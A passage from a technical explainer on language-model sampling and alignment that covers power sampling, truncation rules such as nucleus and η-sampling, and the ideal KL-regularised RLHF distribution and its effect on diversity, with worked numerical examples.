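3. Compute the acceptance ratio a = [global(y′) × local(y)] / [global(y) × local(y′)], where "global" and "local" are the probabilities of the text under the two versions.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below a, add y′ to the collection and make it the current text. Otherwise, add y to the collection once more.
5. Return to step 2 until the collection is large enough.

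For truncation, the ratio is a = W(y′)/W(y), where W(y) is the product of the amounts of probability that the rule kept at each step of y. In the example with top-2 sampling, W is 0.8³ = 0.512 for *aaa* and 0.7³ = 0.343 for *bbb*. A move from *bbb* to *aaa* has a ratio of about 1.49, so the program always accepts it. A move from *aaa* to *bbb* has a ratio of about 0.67, so the program accepts it about 67% of the time and otherwise repeats *aaa*. Local sampling proposes *bbb* slightly too often, and these rejections bring the long-run frequencies back to 4 to 3.

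The collection approaches the global distribution only as it grows, and the repeats make it less informative than the same number of independent texts. Long texts could make this much worse. If truncation keeps 95% of the probability at each step of one 200-token text and 93% at each step of another, the acceptance ratio for moving from the first to the second is (0.93/0.95)²⁰⁰, or about 0.014. A run could therefore stay on one text for a long time, though in the experiments of Tan and colleagues the procedure accepted more than 95% of its proposals.

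### Temperature for tokens and for whole texts

Temperature also has a local and a global version. The global version is the distribution proportional to p(y)^α, with α = 1/τ, which Karan and Du used on reasoning problems. Recent papers call it the power distribution. The local version raises each token's probability to the power α and renormalises at each step. Because of this renormalisation, the two versions differ even though the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities.

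The power distribution and temperature sampling both sharpen a model's distribution, but they can change a text's probability in opposite directions. Suppose a model answers "No" and stops with probability 0.4, and otherwise answers "Yes" and adds one of three equally likely reasons, so that each "Yes" text has probability 0.2. With α = 2, the power distribution squares the probabilities of whole texts to get 0.16 for "No" and 0.04 for each "Yes" text. The probability of "No" rises to 0.16/0.28, or 57%. Temperature sampling at τ = 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first word to get 0.16 for "No" and 0.36 for "Yes". The probability of "No" falls to 0.16/0.52, or 31%.

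Karan and Du prove the general result in *Reasoning with Sampling*. For each possible next token, the power distribution raises the probability of every complete continuation to the power α and then sums the results. Temperature sampling sums the probabilities first and then raises the total to the power α. Compared with the power distribution, temperature sampling therefore favours tokens with many lower-probability continuations over tokens with a few very probable ones.

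The power distribution differs from temperature sampling by a correction factor, ζ(x). It makes the probability of a next token x proportional to p(x)^α × ζ(x), where ζ(x) is the sum, over all ways of completing the text after x, of the completion's probability to the power α. In the example, ζ is 1 for "No" and 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 for "Yes". Multiplying the 0.36 for "Yes" by 1/3 gives 0.12, which restores the ratio of 0.16 to 0.12 between "No" and "Yes". When α is above 1, ζ is small if the completion is uncertain. An exact sampler would need ζ for every candidate token at every step, and for a real model each value is a sum over all possible completions.

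### Sampling from the power distribution

Karan and Du approximate the power distribution with a different Metropolis–Hastings sampler. It extends the text by a block of 192 tokens, using temperature sampling, and then proposes ten revisions to the text so far. For each revision, it picks a random position, resamples everything after it, and accepts or rejects the result using a ratio like the one above. Then it adds the next block. Unlike the independent version, this sampler can keep the beginning of the current text. For answers of 679 tokens, the average length in their mathematics test, it generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and the total grows with the square of the length.

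In Karan and Du's main test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B with plain sampling solved 49.6% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems. It solved 69.0% with temperature sampling at τ = 0.25 and 74.8% with the power sampler at α = 4. So temperature sampling, which needs no extra computation, achieves about three quarters of the power sampler's improvement.

Several 2026 papers try to reduce the computation the method needs. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) starts from temperature sampling and estimates the correction ζ from sampled continuations. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many partial texts in parallel, weights each by how well it fits the power distribution, and occasionally copies those with high weights and drops the others. It reports being at least as accurate as Metropolis–Hastings and up to 17.6 times faster.

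*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* gives reasons to doubt that any of these three methods samples from the power distribution. At large α, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler accepts almost any proposal with a higher probability and rejects almost all others, so it moves towards probable texts instead of exploring. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, the single most probable continuation dominates the estimate of ζ. In a run of *Power-SMC* with 64 partial texts, about eight of them held nearly all the weight within 64 tokens, and by the end the texts came from only six distinct beginnings.

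The paper's next experiment replaced the weights with a simple rule that keeps the 4 most probable of 16 partial texts every 64 tokens and copies them. On MATH500, the unaligned Qwen2.5-7B model scored 70.0% with this rule, 70.6% with *Power-SMC* and 63.1% with temperature sampling. Since the rule does about as well as *Power-SMC* but is not designed to match the power distribution, the gains are more likely to come from selecting probable texts than from sampling accurately.

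To test the power distribution itself, the same researchers trained a model to match it. They used the RLHF objective with the reward β(α − 1) log p(y), where p is the original model and q is the trained one. The average reward minus the KL penalty then equals β times the average of α log p(y) − log q(y), which is highest when q is proportional to p^α. Sharpening the distribution over whole texts is therefore a form of alignment in which the "quality" to maximise is probability under the original model.

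Training brought the model much closer to the power distribution than the samplers did, but accuracy gains varied. An instruction-tuned Qwen model's accuracy rose from 75.4% with temperature sampling to 78.4% after training. Phi-3.5-mini reached 43.6%, below the 46.6% it scored with *Power-SMC*. The unaligned Qwen model collapsed during training and gave answers that were far too short.

The collapse to very short answers follows from the target distribution. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a particular 10-token text is about 9 times as probable as a particular 20-token one. Raising the probabilities to the power α = 4 increases that ratio to about 7,500. Longer texts can make up for this as a group only if there are enough of them, and raising probabilities to a power also weakens the advantage of their greater number. The approximate samplers avoid very short answers because these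 samplers don't reach their target distribution.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports better results from a similar idea. During training, the model generates several candidate answers, and the power distribution of a frozen teacher model determines each one's weight. On MATH500, this training raised single-answer accuracy by up to 23.0 percentage points over the untrained model at the same temperature. For a model already trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, lowering the temperature gave no improvement, but this training added 4.4 points. These results show that a model can learn to produce in one attempt what previously took a search over many candidates. However, they measure only accuracy, which can improve without the model matching the power distribution.

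## Why removing unlikely tokens can improve text

Truncation rules such as nucleus sampling give many tokens a probability of zero, including some that people use. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) ran five open models over human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles. On average, nucleus sampling with π = 0.9 would have removed 8.8% of the tokens that the writers chose. If a text contains even one removed token, the truncated model gives the whole text a probability of zero, and its perplexity, the standard measure of a language model, is infinite.

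Removing unlikely tokens usually improves the generated text. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, quote MAUVE scores for GPT-2 Large of 0.845 with plain sampling and 0.936 with nucleus sampling. For GPT-2 medium, the scores are 0.373 and 0.915. Raters in Wiher and colleagues' study also usually ranked plain samples last.

### Precision and recall

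Meister and colleagues (2023) explain the conflict in terms of a generator's precision and recall. Precision is how much of the text it produces is plausible, and recall is how much of the plausible text it can produce. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version of these measures. Precision is the share of the model's probability that falls on texts possible in the reference distribution, and recall is the share of the reference distribution's probability that falls on texts the model can produce.

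Ordinary training strongly favours recall. It minimises the average of −log q(y) over human texts, and this loss grows without limit as the probability of any training text approaches zero. Training penalises a small probability on a bad token much less heavily, so the model learns to keep some probability on every token. The softmax function that produces its probabilities also can't output an exact zero.

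According to Meister and colleagues, truncation gives up recall to gain precision. They argue that this suits most uses, because readers remember even one bad text but rarely notice that the model can no longer produce some good ones.

Several measures of the distance between two distributions make this more exact. Let h be the reference distribution and q the model's distribution after the adaptor:

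forward cross-entropy = −Σ h(y) log q(y)

reverse cross-entropy = −Σ q(y) log h(y)

total variation = Σ |h(y) − q(y)|

Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ KL(h ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m is the average of h and q

The forward cross-entropy rewards recall, since it is infinite if q assigns zero probability to any token that has nonzero probability under h. The reverse cross-entropy rewards precision because it is lowest when q puts all its probability on the most probable token under h. The other two measures are symmetric and balance precision and recall.

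Subtracting an entropy turns each cross-entropy into a KL divergence. The forward version subtracts the entropy of h, which the adaptor does not affect. The reverse version subtracts the entropy of q, so the reverse KL divergence, unlike the reverse cross-entropy, penalises a model that has become too narrow.

Suppose the reference gives four tokens A to D the probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01, and the model gives them 0.45, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.10. The model's main mistake is to overrate D. Here are the measures in bits (total variation has no unit) as truncation removes more tokens:

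| Tokens kept | Forward cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | Reverse KL | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–D | 1.65 | 2.01 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| A–C | infinite | 1.50 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| A, B | infinite | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| A | infinite | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Removing D improves every measure except the forward cross-entropy. Removing C as well worsens the last three measures, but the reverse cross-entropy keeps falling until only A is left.

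### Do the measures predict better text?

Meister and colleagues tested their account on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and the small version of GPT-Neo, an open model of similar design. They applied temperature, top-k, nucleus, locally typical and η-sampling, each at many settings. For every combination, they generated 1,000 texts by having the model continue 35-token openings of web pages up to a length of 512 tokens. They scored the texts with MAUVE and averaged the scores over five random seeds.

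They also compared the adapted next-token distributions with two references at each position in the human texts. The first was the distribution of GPT-J, a model about 50 times larger than the two small models. The second put all the probability on the token the writer used. To avoid infinite values, they added a millionth to each probability where necessary. The table gives the range of rank correlations with MAUVE across the three models. A negative value means settings closer to the reference tend to score higher.

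| Measure | Reference: GPT-J | Reference: the writer's token |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | −0.73 to −0.80 | −0.25 to −0.50 |
| Total variation | −0.73 to −0.77 | −0.02 to −0.18 |
| Forward KL | −0.33 to −0.49 | −0.42 to −0.61 |
| Forward cross-entropy | −0.41 to −0.55 | −0.42 to −0.61 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | −0.11 to 0.08 | −0.02 to −0.18 |

Stronger adaptors raised the forward cross-entropy and lowered the reverse cross-entropy, as the account predicts. But this is weak support for the account, because almost any rule that moves probability towards the top tokens would do the same, whether or not the removed tokens were bad.

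The correlations don't fully support the paper's summary, that measures emphasising precision correlate best with quality. Meister and colleagues chose reverse cross-entropy as their main measure of precision, but with GPT-J as the reference, its correlation with MAUVE is close to zero. The best MAUVE scores came from intermediate settings, partly because MAUVE itself rewards both precision and recall.

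Total variation from GPT-J correlates well with MAUVE, but it rises steadily as the adaptors get stronger. Plain sampling therefore scores best on this measure, so the correlation probably comes mostly from settings that truncate far too much. The measure can't explain why some truncation is better than none. GPT-J is also a doubtful standard of precision because it was trained on likelihood too and also gives every token some probability.

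With the writer's token as the reference, total variation falls as the adaptors get stronger. Meister and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for this, but there is a simple one. When the reference puts all its probability on one token, total variation depends only on the probability the model gives that token, and falls as that probability rises. On average, the token's probability is highest when the model always puts all its probability on the token it ranks first. The reverse cross-entropy depends on the same probability, which is why the two measures have identical correlations in that column.

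The experiment shows that adaptors trade one kind of error for another, but not that people like the resulting text more. Meister and colleagues collected no human ratings because rating so many settings would have cost too much.

### How small errors add up

A low rate of bad tokens can spoil most long texts. If each token has a 1% chance of being bad, about 87% of 200-token texts will contain at least one bad token (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), and half will contain one within the first 69 tokens. At the 0.1% rate that Meister and colleagues use in their example, about 18% of 200-token texts will contain at least one.

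Perplexity rises very little when a model gives a small amount of probability to bad tokens. Suppose a model matches the distribution of human text, except that it scales down the probability of every good token by 1% and spreads the difference over bad ones. The log-probability of human text falls by only 0.0145 bits per token, and perplexity rises by about 1%. Yet 87% of the model's 200-token texts contain a bad token. A model can therefore predict text very well but still write poorly. A truncation rule that removed only the bad tokens and rescaled the rest would restore the human distribution exactly.

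The harm one bad token does can depend on the model. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four words in its training text. Such a model gives zero probability to anything it hasn't seen, so the usual remedy, smoothing, mixes in a small probability for every word. Their smoothed model wrote sensibly until it drew one of these extra words. The last four words then formed a sequence it had never seen, so it had no counts to use and the rest was nonsense. A neural model can generalise to unfamiliar contexts, so it may recover from an odd word where a 5-gram model can't.

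### Truncation as undoing smoothing

Hewitt and colleagues propose that neural models also smooth, although nobody tells them to. Developers often train on each text only once, so the model always faces text it hasn't seen and has to hedge against surprises. They write the model's next-token distribution as a mixture:

model = λ × true distribution + (1 − λ) × noise

The paper assumes that the noise is close to uniform over the vocabulary and that λ is close to 1, for example at least 0.8. It also assumes that λ is higher where the true distribution has high entropy, and calls this probably its "most tenuous assumption".

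Under these assumptions, a token that could never occur in the context gets all its probability from the noise. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, 20% of the distribution is noise, and no token gets more than twice an even share of that noise, an impossible token has a probability of at most 2 × 0.2/50,000 = 0.000008. Any token above that threshold must be possible, so truncation should keep it. The entropy assumption makes the bound even lower for flat distributions, which leads to the η-sampling rule.

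Nucleus sampling breaks this principle. When a document starts with "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96. Nucleus sampling with π = 0.95 therefore removes every other continuation, while η-sampling keeps several.

Hewitt and colleagues compared the two rules by showing people the opening of a document and the last 70 tokens of two long continuations, then asking which ending more plausibly belonged to the same document. People chose the η-sampling ending 159 times and the nucleus sampling ending 118 times, with 17 ties (p = 0.014). In another test, the researchers repeated the last three tokens of a prompt five more times and had GPT-2 Large continue the text. The model kept repeating in 47% of continuations with nucleus sampling and 26% with η-sampling. The two rules scored about the same on MAUVE.

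These results favour one truncation rule over another and support the view that nucleus sampling removes too many tokens when the model is confident. They don't test whether the model's errors resemble uniform noise, and the thresholds suggest that the errors don't. Hewitt and colleagues give 0.0009 as a typical setting for ε, the highest threshold that η-sampling can use. This is more than 100 times the bound in the example. If the noise were nearly uniform, a threshold that high would remove many possible tokens without improving precision.

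### Errors from the output layer

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, drop the assumption of uniform noise. They assume only that the model never underestimates a token too badly, meaning that its log-probability is at most δ below the true value. A bound on overestimation follows in three steps, with h as the true distribution and q as the model's:

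1. For every token j, q(j) is at least e^(−δ) × h(j).
2. All the tokens other than i therefore have a total probability under q of at least e^(−δ) × (1 − h(i)).
3. Since probabilities add up to one, q(i) is at most 1 − e^(−δ) × (1 − h(i)).

If token i is impossible, h(i) is zero and q(i) is at most 1 − e^(−δ). A threshold at or above this value removes every impossible token.

The guarantee is sound, but it requires a very high threshold or a very accurate model. With 20% noise, as before, the model gives each token at least 80% of its true probability, and the guaranteed threshold is 0.2. This is much higher than 0.000008 because all the noise could now fall on one token. A threshold of 0.0009 would be safe only if the model gave every token at least 99.91% of its true probability. The theorem shows why a threshold can work in principle, but it doesn't justify the thresholds people use.

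Finlayson and colleagues also point to a specific source of error, called the softmax bottleneck. At each step the model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden state, and a fixed matrix W turns this list into a score for each token. GPT-2's hidden state has roughly a thousand numbers, but its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the model can produce only a small subset of all possible distributions. If the true distributions lie outside this subset, some error will remain however long the model is trained.

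The bottleneck can help a sampler identify tokens that must be possible. If the model has minimised its cross-entropy with the true distribution h, then Wᵀh = Wᵀq. If every distribution that satisfies this equation in place of h gives a token nonzero probability, that token must be possible.

In the paper's example with three tokens, W is (0.55, 0.71, 0.29), the model's probabilities are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, and no true probability exceeds 1.9 times the model's. The distribution (0, 0.70, 0.30) fits these conditions, up to rounding, so the first token's true probability may be zero. No distribution that fits gives the second or third token zero probability. The sampler therefore rejects the first token, which the model gives 0.33, and keeps the third, which it gives 0.17. No threshold could do this. A threshold based on the factor of 1.9 alone would be 0.47 and would keep only the second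 token.

The researchers built a sampler on this principle and tested it with GPT-2. With heavy truncation, the largest model had a MAUVE score of 89.6 out of 100 with the new sampler and 87.1 with η-sampling, and the new sampler also did better with the three smaller models. Both samplers rejected the same share of tokens in human-written text, so the improvement came from a better choice of which tokens to remove. Adding more of the constraints from W improved the score further. This is fairly good evidence that the output layer causes some of the errors.

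With each sampler at its best setting, however, neither was consistently better, and any difference for readers was small. Human raters preferred the new sampler by 48% to 47% in one comparison and 43% to 38% in another.

### Is the tail mostly error?

Under both theories, the model gives too much probability to bad tokens in its tail, the many tokens it rates as unlikely. People should then use those tokens less often than the model predicts, but Garcés Arias and colleagues found that they use them about as often. The tokens that nucleus sampling with π = 0.9 removed had about 8% of the model's probability, and human writers chose them 8.8% of the time. The two figures were also close for other rules and settings.

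A model can give the tail the right total probability but divide it badly among the tokens there. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) tested this in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*. They trained a GPT-2 model on web text and treated its output as an artificial language, so they knew the true probability of each sentence. Then they trained new models on a million sentences of that output. The new models underestimated the probability of sentences from the language, especially rare ones, and tended to overestimate the probability of corrupted sentences. More training data reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it.

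Truncation probably removes good rare words along with bad ones. But Garcés Arias and colleagues measured the tail only in human-written contexts. When a model writes, each odd token it samples becomes part of the context for the next, and its tail may become less reliable as the text drifts away from human writing. This would help explain why Holtzman and colleagues found untruncated samples less predictable than human text.

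### Models trained on reward

Most of these arguments start from likelihood training, so they apply less directly to an aligned model. RLHF scores answers that the model itself has sampled. Bad answers lower the average reward, but never giving some good answers doesn't directly lower it. Alignment should therefore raise precision and lower recall by itself, so truncation should help less. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) reports this pattern in instruction-tuned models compared with their pretrained versions. The argument is weaker for DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers and doesn't sample the model's own mistakes.

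Hewitt and colleagues' reason for smoothing is also weaker here, because reward training doesn't penalize a model for failing to predict unseen text. But the tail from pretraining may remain, because training on sampled answers rarely draws very unlikely tokens and so provides little feedback on them.

Aligned models still have the softmax bottleneck, since alignment normally keeps the same kind of output layer. Finlayson and colleagues' test for possible tokens doesn't apply to them, because it relies on the equation Wᵀh = Wᵀq, which holds only for a model that minimises cross-entropy. It is also unclear what the "true distribution" would be for an aligned model, since the aim is no longer to match human text.

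Small errors accumulate over a text in the same way for any model, and only the error rate differs. If alignment cut the rate of bad tokens from 1% to 0.1%, the share of 200-token texts without a bad token would rise from 13% to 82%. At 2,000 tokens the share would fall back to about 13%, so long answers still need a very low error rate. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) found that truncation mainly helps instruction-tuned models whose output collapses at high temperature, which is one reason to expect a low error rate at ordinary settings.

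Unlikely tokens also affect reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) reports that they cause mismatches between the probabilities computed in sampling and in training, and that these mismatches add up over a text. It proposes excluding these tokens from the training objective. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) finds that some unlikely tokens are only noise, but others, such as "wait", let a model try another line of reasoning.

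## What the alignment objective does to likelihood and diversity

The goal of the last stage of RLHF is to find the model q+ that maximises average reward minus β × KL(q+ ‖ p), where p is the prior. This problem has an exact solution, so one can calculate how perfect training would change the prior's outputs.

### The ideal aligned distribution

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model multiplies each text's probability under the prior by exp(r/β):

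p+(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward of text y, and Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all texts, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. The ideal aligned distribution is p+. Physicists call a distribution of this form a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof:

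1. Taking logarithms of the formula for p+ gives r(y) = β log [p+(y)/p(y)] + β log Z.
2. For a model q, the objective is the average of r(y) − β log [q(y)/p(y)] over texts drawn from q. Substituting for r(y) turns this into the average of β log Z − β log [q(y)/p+(y)].
3. The average of log [q(y)/p+(y)] is KL(q ‖ p+), so the objective equals β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ p+).

The first term is the same for every q, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals p+. So p+ is the only optimum, and any other model q scores exactly β × KL(q ‖ p+) lower on the objective. The proof requires Z to be finite, which it is whenever the reward has an upper limit.

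Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reward as evidence about which texts are good. On this view, alignment consists of choosing a target distribution and training a model to approximate it. A model can therefore lose diversity either because the target distribution has little of it or because the trained model approximates that distribution poorly.

Without the KL penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the text with the highest reward, or on several texts if they tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every text.

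### The reward implied by a model

The equation in step 1 also works in reverse. Given a prior and an aligned model, Rafailov and colleagues recover a reward for which the aligned model is exactly optimal:

r(y) = β log [q+(y)/p(y)] + a constant

The constant, β log Z, is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of Bradley–Terry preferences. This is why DPO does not need a separate reward model.

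Almost any aligned model, even a badly trained one, is therefore optimal for some reward, but that reward may not match a reward model's scores or people's preferences. The prior and the aligned model also determine only the ratio r/β, so doubling both r and β would leave p+ unchanged. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the implied reward is undefined for texts with zero probability under the prior and unreliable for texts with very small probability.

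### Three rates of change

Write λ for 1/β. At λ = 0, p+ is the prior, and as λ grows the reward has more influence, so the ideal distributions for all values of λ form a path that starts at the prior. Along it, the probability of a text changes at the rate

p+(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

which *BRAT* (2026) uses to analyse the path. Texts with above-average reward gain probability and the others lose it.

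To find how the average of some quantity f changes, multiply this rate by f(y) and sum over all texts. The result is the covariance of f and r under p+, an identity that also appears in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025). Covariance is positive if f tends to be high where r is high, and negative if f tends to be low there. The variance of r is its covariance with itself. This gives the first two rates below:

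| Quantity under p+ | Rate of change as λ grows |
|---|---|
| Average reward | Var(r) |
| Average log-probability under the prior | Cov(log p, r) |
| Entropy | −Cov(log p, r) − λ × Var(r) |

The entropy of p+ is the average of −log p+(y), which equals −log p(y) − λ r(y) + log Z. As λ increases, the average of the first term changes at a rate of −Cov(log p, r), the average of the second at −λ Var(r) minus the average reward, and log Z at the average reward. The average rewards cancel, so the entropy changes at a rate of −Cov(log p, r) − λ Var(r).

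A variance is never negative, so average reward never falls along the path. Likelihood under the prior rises if the prior already favours high-reward texts and falls if it favours low-reward ones. Entropy can also rise or fall at first, but the λ × Var(r) term always pushes it down, and the weight of that term increases as the penalty gets weaker.

### Four replies

Suppose the prior gives four replies the probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 1. With β = 1, the formula multiplies these probabilities by 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 2.72. Dividing the products by their sum, 2.56, gives the second row of the table. Log-probabilities and entropies are in nats.

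| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Average reward | Average log p | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.65 | −1.14 | 1.14 |
| β = 1 | 0.195 | 0.319 | 0.433 | 0.053 | 1.24 | −1.50 | 1.20 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.197 | 0.726 | 0.033 | 1.68 | −1.74 | 0.80 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.958 | 0.006 | 1.96 | −1.88 | 0.20 |

At β = 1, the replies have become less probable under the prior but slightly more varied, which shows that likelihood can fall without diversity falling. At β = 0.25, they are even less probable and have lost nearly all their variety.

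The rates explain this. At the prior, Var(r) is 0.53 and Cov(log p, r) is −0.34, so entropy initially rises at a rate of 0.34. It peaks at about 1.25 nats when β is near 1.7, where the first three replies are almost equally probable. It is already falling at β = 1 and drops below the prior's entropy at β ≈ 0.83.

Other rewards would give a different result. If the most probable reply had a reward of 2 and the third reply had 0, alignment at β = 1 would raise the average log-probability from −1.14 to −0.88 and lower the entropy to 0.71 nats.

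Raising both is impossible. The identity from the first section, which splits information content into entropy and KL divergence, gives for any aligned model q+:

change in entropy = fall in average log p − KL(q+ ‖ p)

At β = 1, the average log-probability falls by 0.36 nats and the KL divergence is 0.30 nats, so entropy rises by the difference, 0.06 nats. An aligned model's entropy must therefore fall if its texts become more probable under the prior on average, but may rise or fall if they become less probable. This holds regardless of how well the training went. However, entropy counts every rewording as a different text, so it doesn't show whether the replies also differ in meaning.

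The same calculus helps explain why average reward rises during RLHF roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the prior, a pattern that Korbak and colleagues list as unexplained by their account. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) proves that this divergence grows at the rate λ × Var(r). While the variance stays roughly constant, the reward gain is λ × Var(r) and the divergence is λ² × Var(r)/2, so the gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence. For the four replies at β = 1, the predicted gain is 0.56 and the true gain is 0.59. This explains the observed pattern only if real training stays close to the ideal path.

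### Weak penalties and small reward gaps

Developers often hope that the KL penalty will preserve diversity, but it can leave some answers with almost no probability. In the example, the first reply keeps a probability of only 0.001 at β = 0.25. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that p+ gives nonzero probability to every answer that the prior allows, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, but this guarantee means little in practice when the probability can be so small.

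GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula. They compare two answers under p+, so that Z cancels:

p+(y₁)/p+(y₂) = p(y₁)/p(y₂) × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β)

With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a gap of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 × 10⁴³. The highest-reward answer then has almost all the probability unless the prior made it extremely unlikely. A more accurate training method would only bring the model closer to this concentrated target.

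When β is below 1, the ideal model also exaggerates the majority preference among raters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the reward gap is log 1.5. If the prior gives both answers equal probability and β = 1, the ideal model produces A and B in the same 60:40 ratio. With β = 0.1, the odds of 1.5 become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and A gets 98% of their combined probability. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a general version of this result.

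That paper traces the problem to the KL penalty doing two jobs at once. The penalty rewards entropy, and it also rewards high log-probability under the prior, with the same coefficient β for both. The paper proposes setting the two separately. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum with an additional entropy bonus of strength η, which is proportional to

p(y)^(β/(β + η)) × exp(r(y)/(β + η))

The bonus flattens the prior and reduces the influence of the reward. With β = 0.25 and η = 0.75, the four replies have probabilities of 0.10, 0.23, 0.53 and 0.15. Entropy rises from 0.20 to 1.18 nats, but average reward falls from 1.96 to 1.43.

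People also often suggest reversing the penalty, from KL(q+ ‖ p) to KL(p ‖ q+), because they expect the reversed form to cover more of the prior. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the reversed penalty leads to a different family of optima, which can also be concentrated. At β = 0.25, it would give the third reply a probability of 0.86, compared with 0.96 under the usual penalty.

### Equal rewards

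On tasks with checkable answers, correct answers usually get a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of 0. The exponential factor for two correct answers is then 1, so their odds under p+ are the same as under the prior. If the prior produces one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the ideal model, for any β.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity, since they want all good answers to be probable. But alignment removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in the same uneven proportions as in the prior. "Designed to mode collapse" is therefore a fair description when the penalty is weak and rewards are unequal, but an overstatement when rewards are equal.

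When both rewards and prior probabilities differ, β decides which answer is more probable. Two answers have equal probability under p+ when

β = [r(y₂) − r(y₁)] / [log p(y₁) − log p(y₂)]

In one of the paper's simulations, two good answers have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 under the prior. The formula predicts a switch from the first answer to the second at β = 0.132, and the trained distribution did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Among the four replies, the third overtakes the second at β = 1.44.

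### MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues use this condition to build a remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation or MARA, which changes the rewards so that all good answers have the same probability under the optimum. For each batch of sampled answers, the program does the following:

1. It treats every answer with a reward of at least some threshold as good.
2. It picks the good answer z with the highest probability under the prior as an anchor.
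3. It replaces the reward of each good answer y with r(z) + β × (log p(z) − log p(y)), and leaves the other rewards alone.

A good answer that is rare under the prior gets a bonus that exactly offsets its rarity. The bonus is usually small. For example, with β = 0.01, an answer 1,000 times less probable than the anchor gets 0.07 extra points.

The method ignores differences in reward above the threshold. For the four replies with β = 0.25 and a threshold of 1, replies 2, 3 and 4 would each have a probability of 0.33. Entropy would return to 1.14 nats, but average reward would fall from 1.96 to 1.32. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether answers with a reward of 2 are really better than answers with a reward of 1.

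If infinitely many free-text answers pass the threshold, no distribution can give them all the same probability. A length limit makes the number finite, but most possible texts are long, so an exact optimum could favour long answers. Real training uses only the answers that the model samples, so it probably stays far from this extreme.

In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on user requests with a reward model. They tested MARA against GRPO and RLOO, two standard algorithms that compare each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. For each test prompt, they generated ten answers, scored them with a second reward model, and estimated how many were distinct in content. The semantic measure is the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. The table gives standard errors after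 the ± sign.

| Model | Test reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 4.01 ± 0.25 | 0.220 ± 0.009 |
| GRPO | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 3.96 ± 0.25 | 0.193 ± 0.009 |
| RLOO | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 3.88 ± 0.24 | 0.192 ± 0.008 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 4.14 ± 0.23 | 0.186 ± 0.008 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 4.62 ± 0.26 | 0.193 ± 0.009 |

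MARA with the reversed penalty has the highest test reward and the most distinct answers, but many of the other differences are within the margin of error. Semantic diversity fell with every method, including MARA. The standard algorithms hardly reduced the number of distinct answers in this test, so there was little collapse for MARA to repair.

In a drug design task, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules in 10,000 attempts, compared with 6,569 for the usual method. It did not consistently improve broader measures of the molecules' structural diversity.

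### Collapse that the optimum doesn't require

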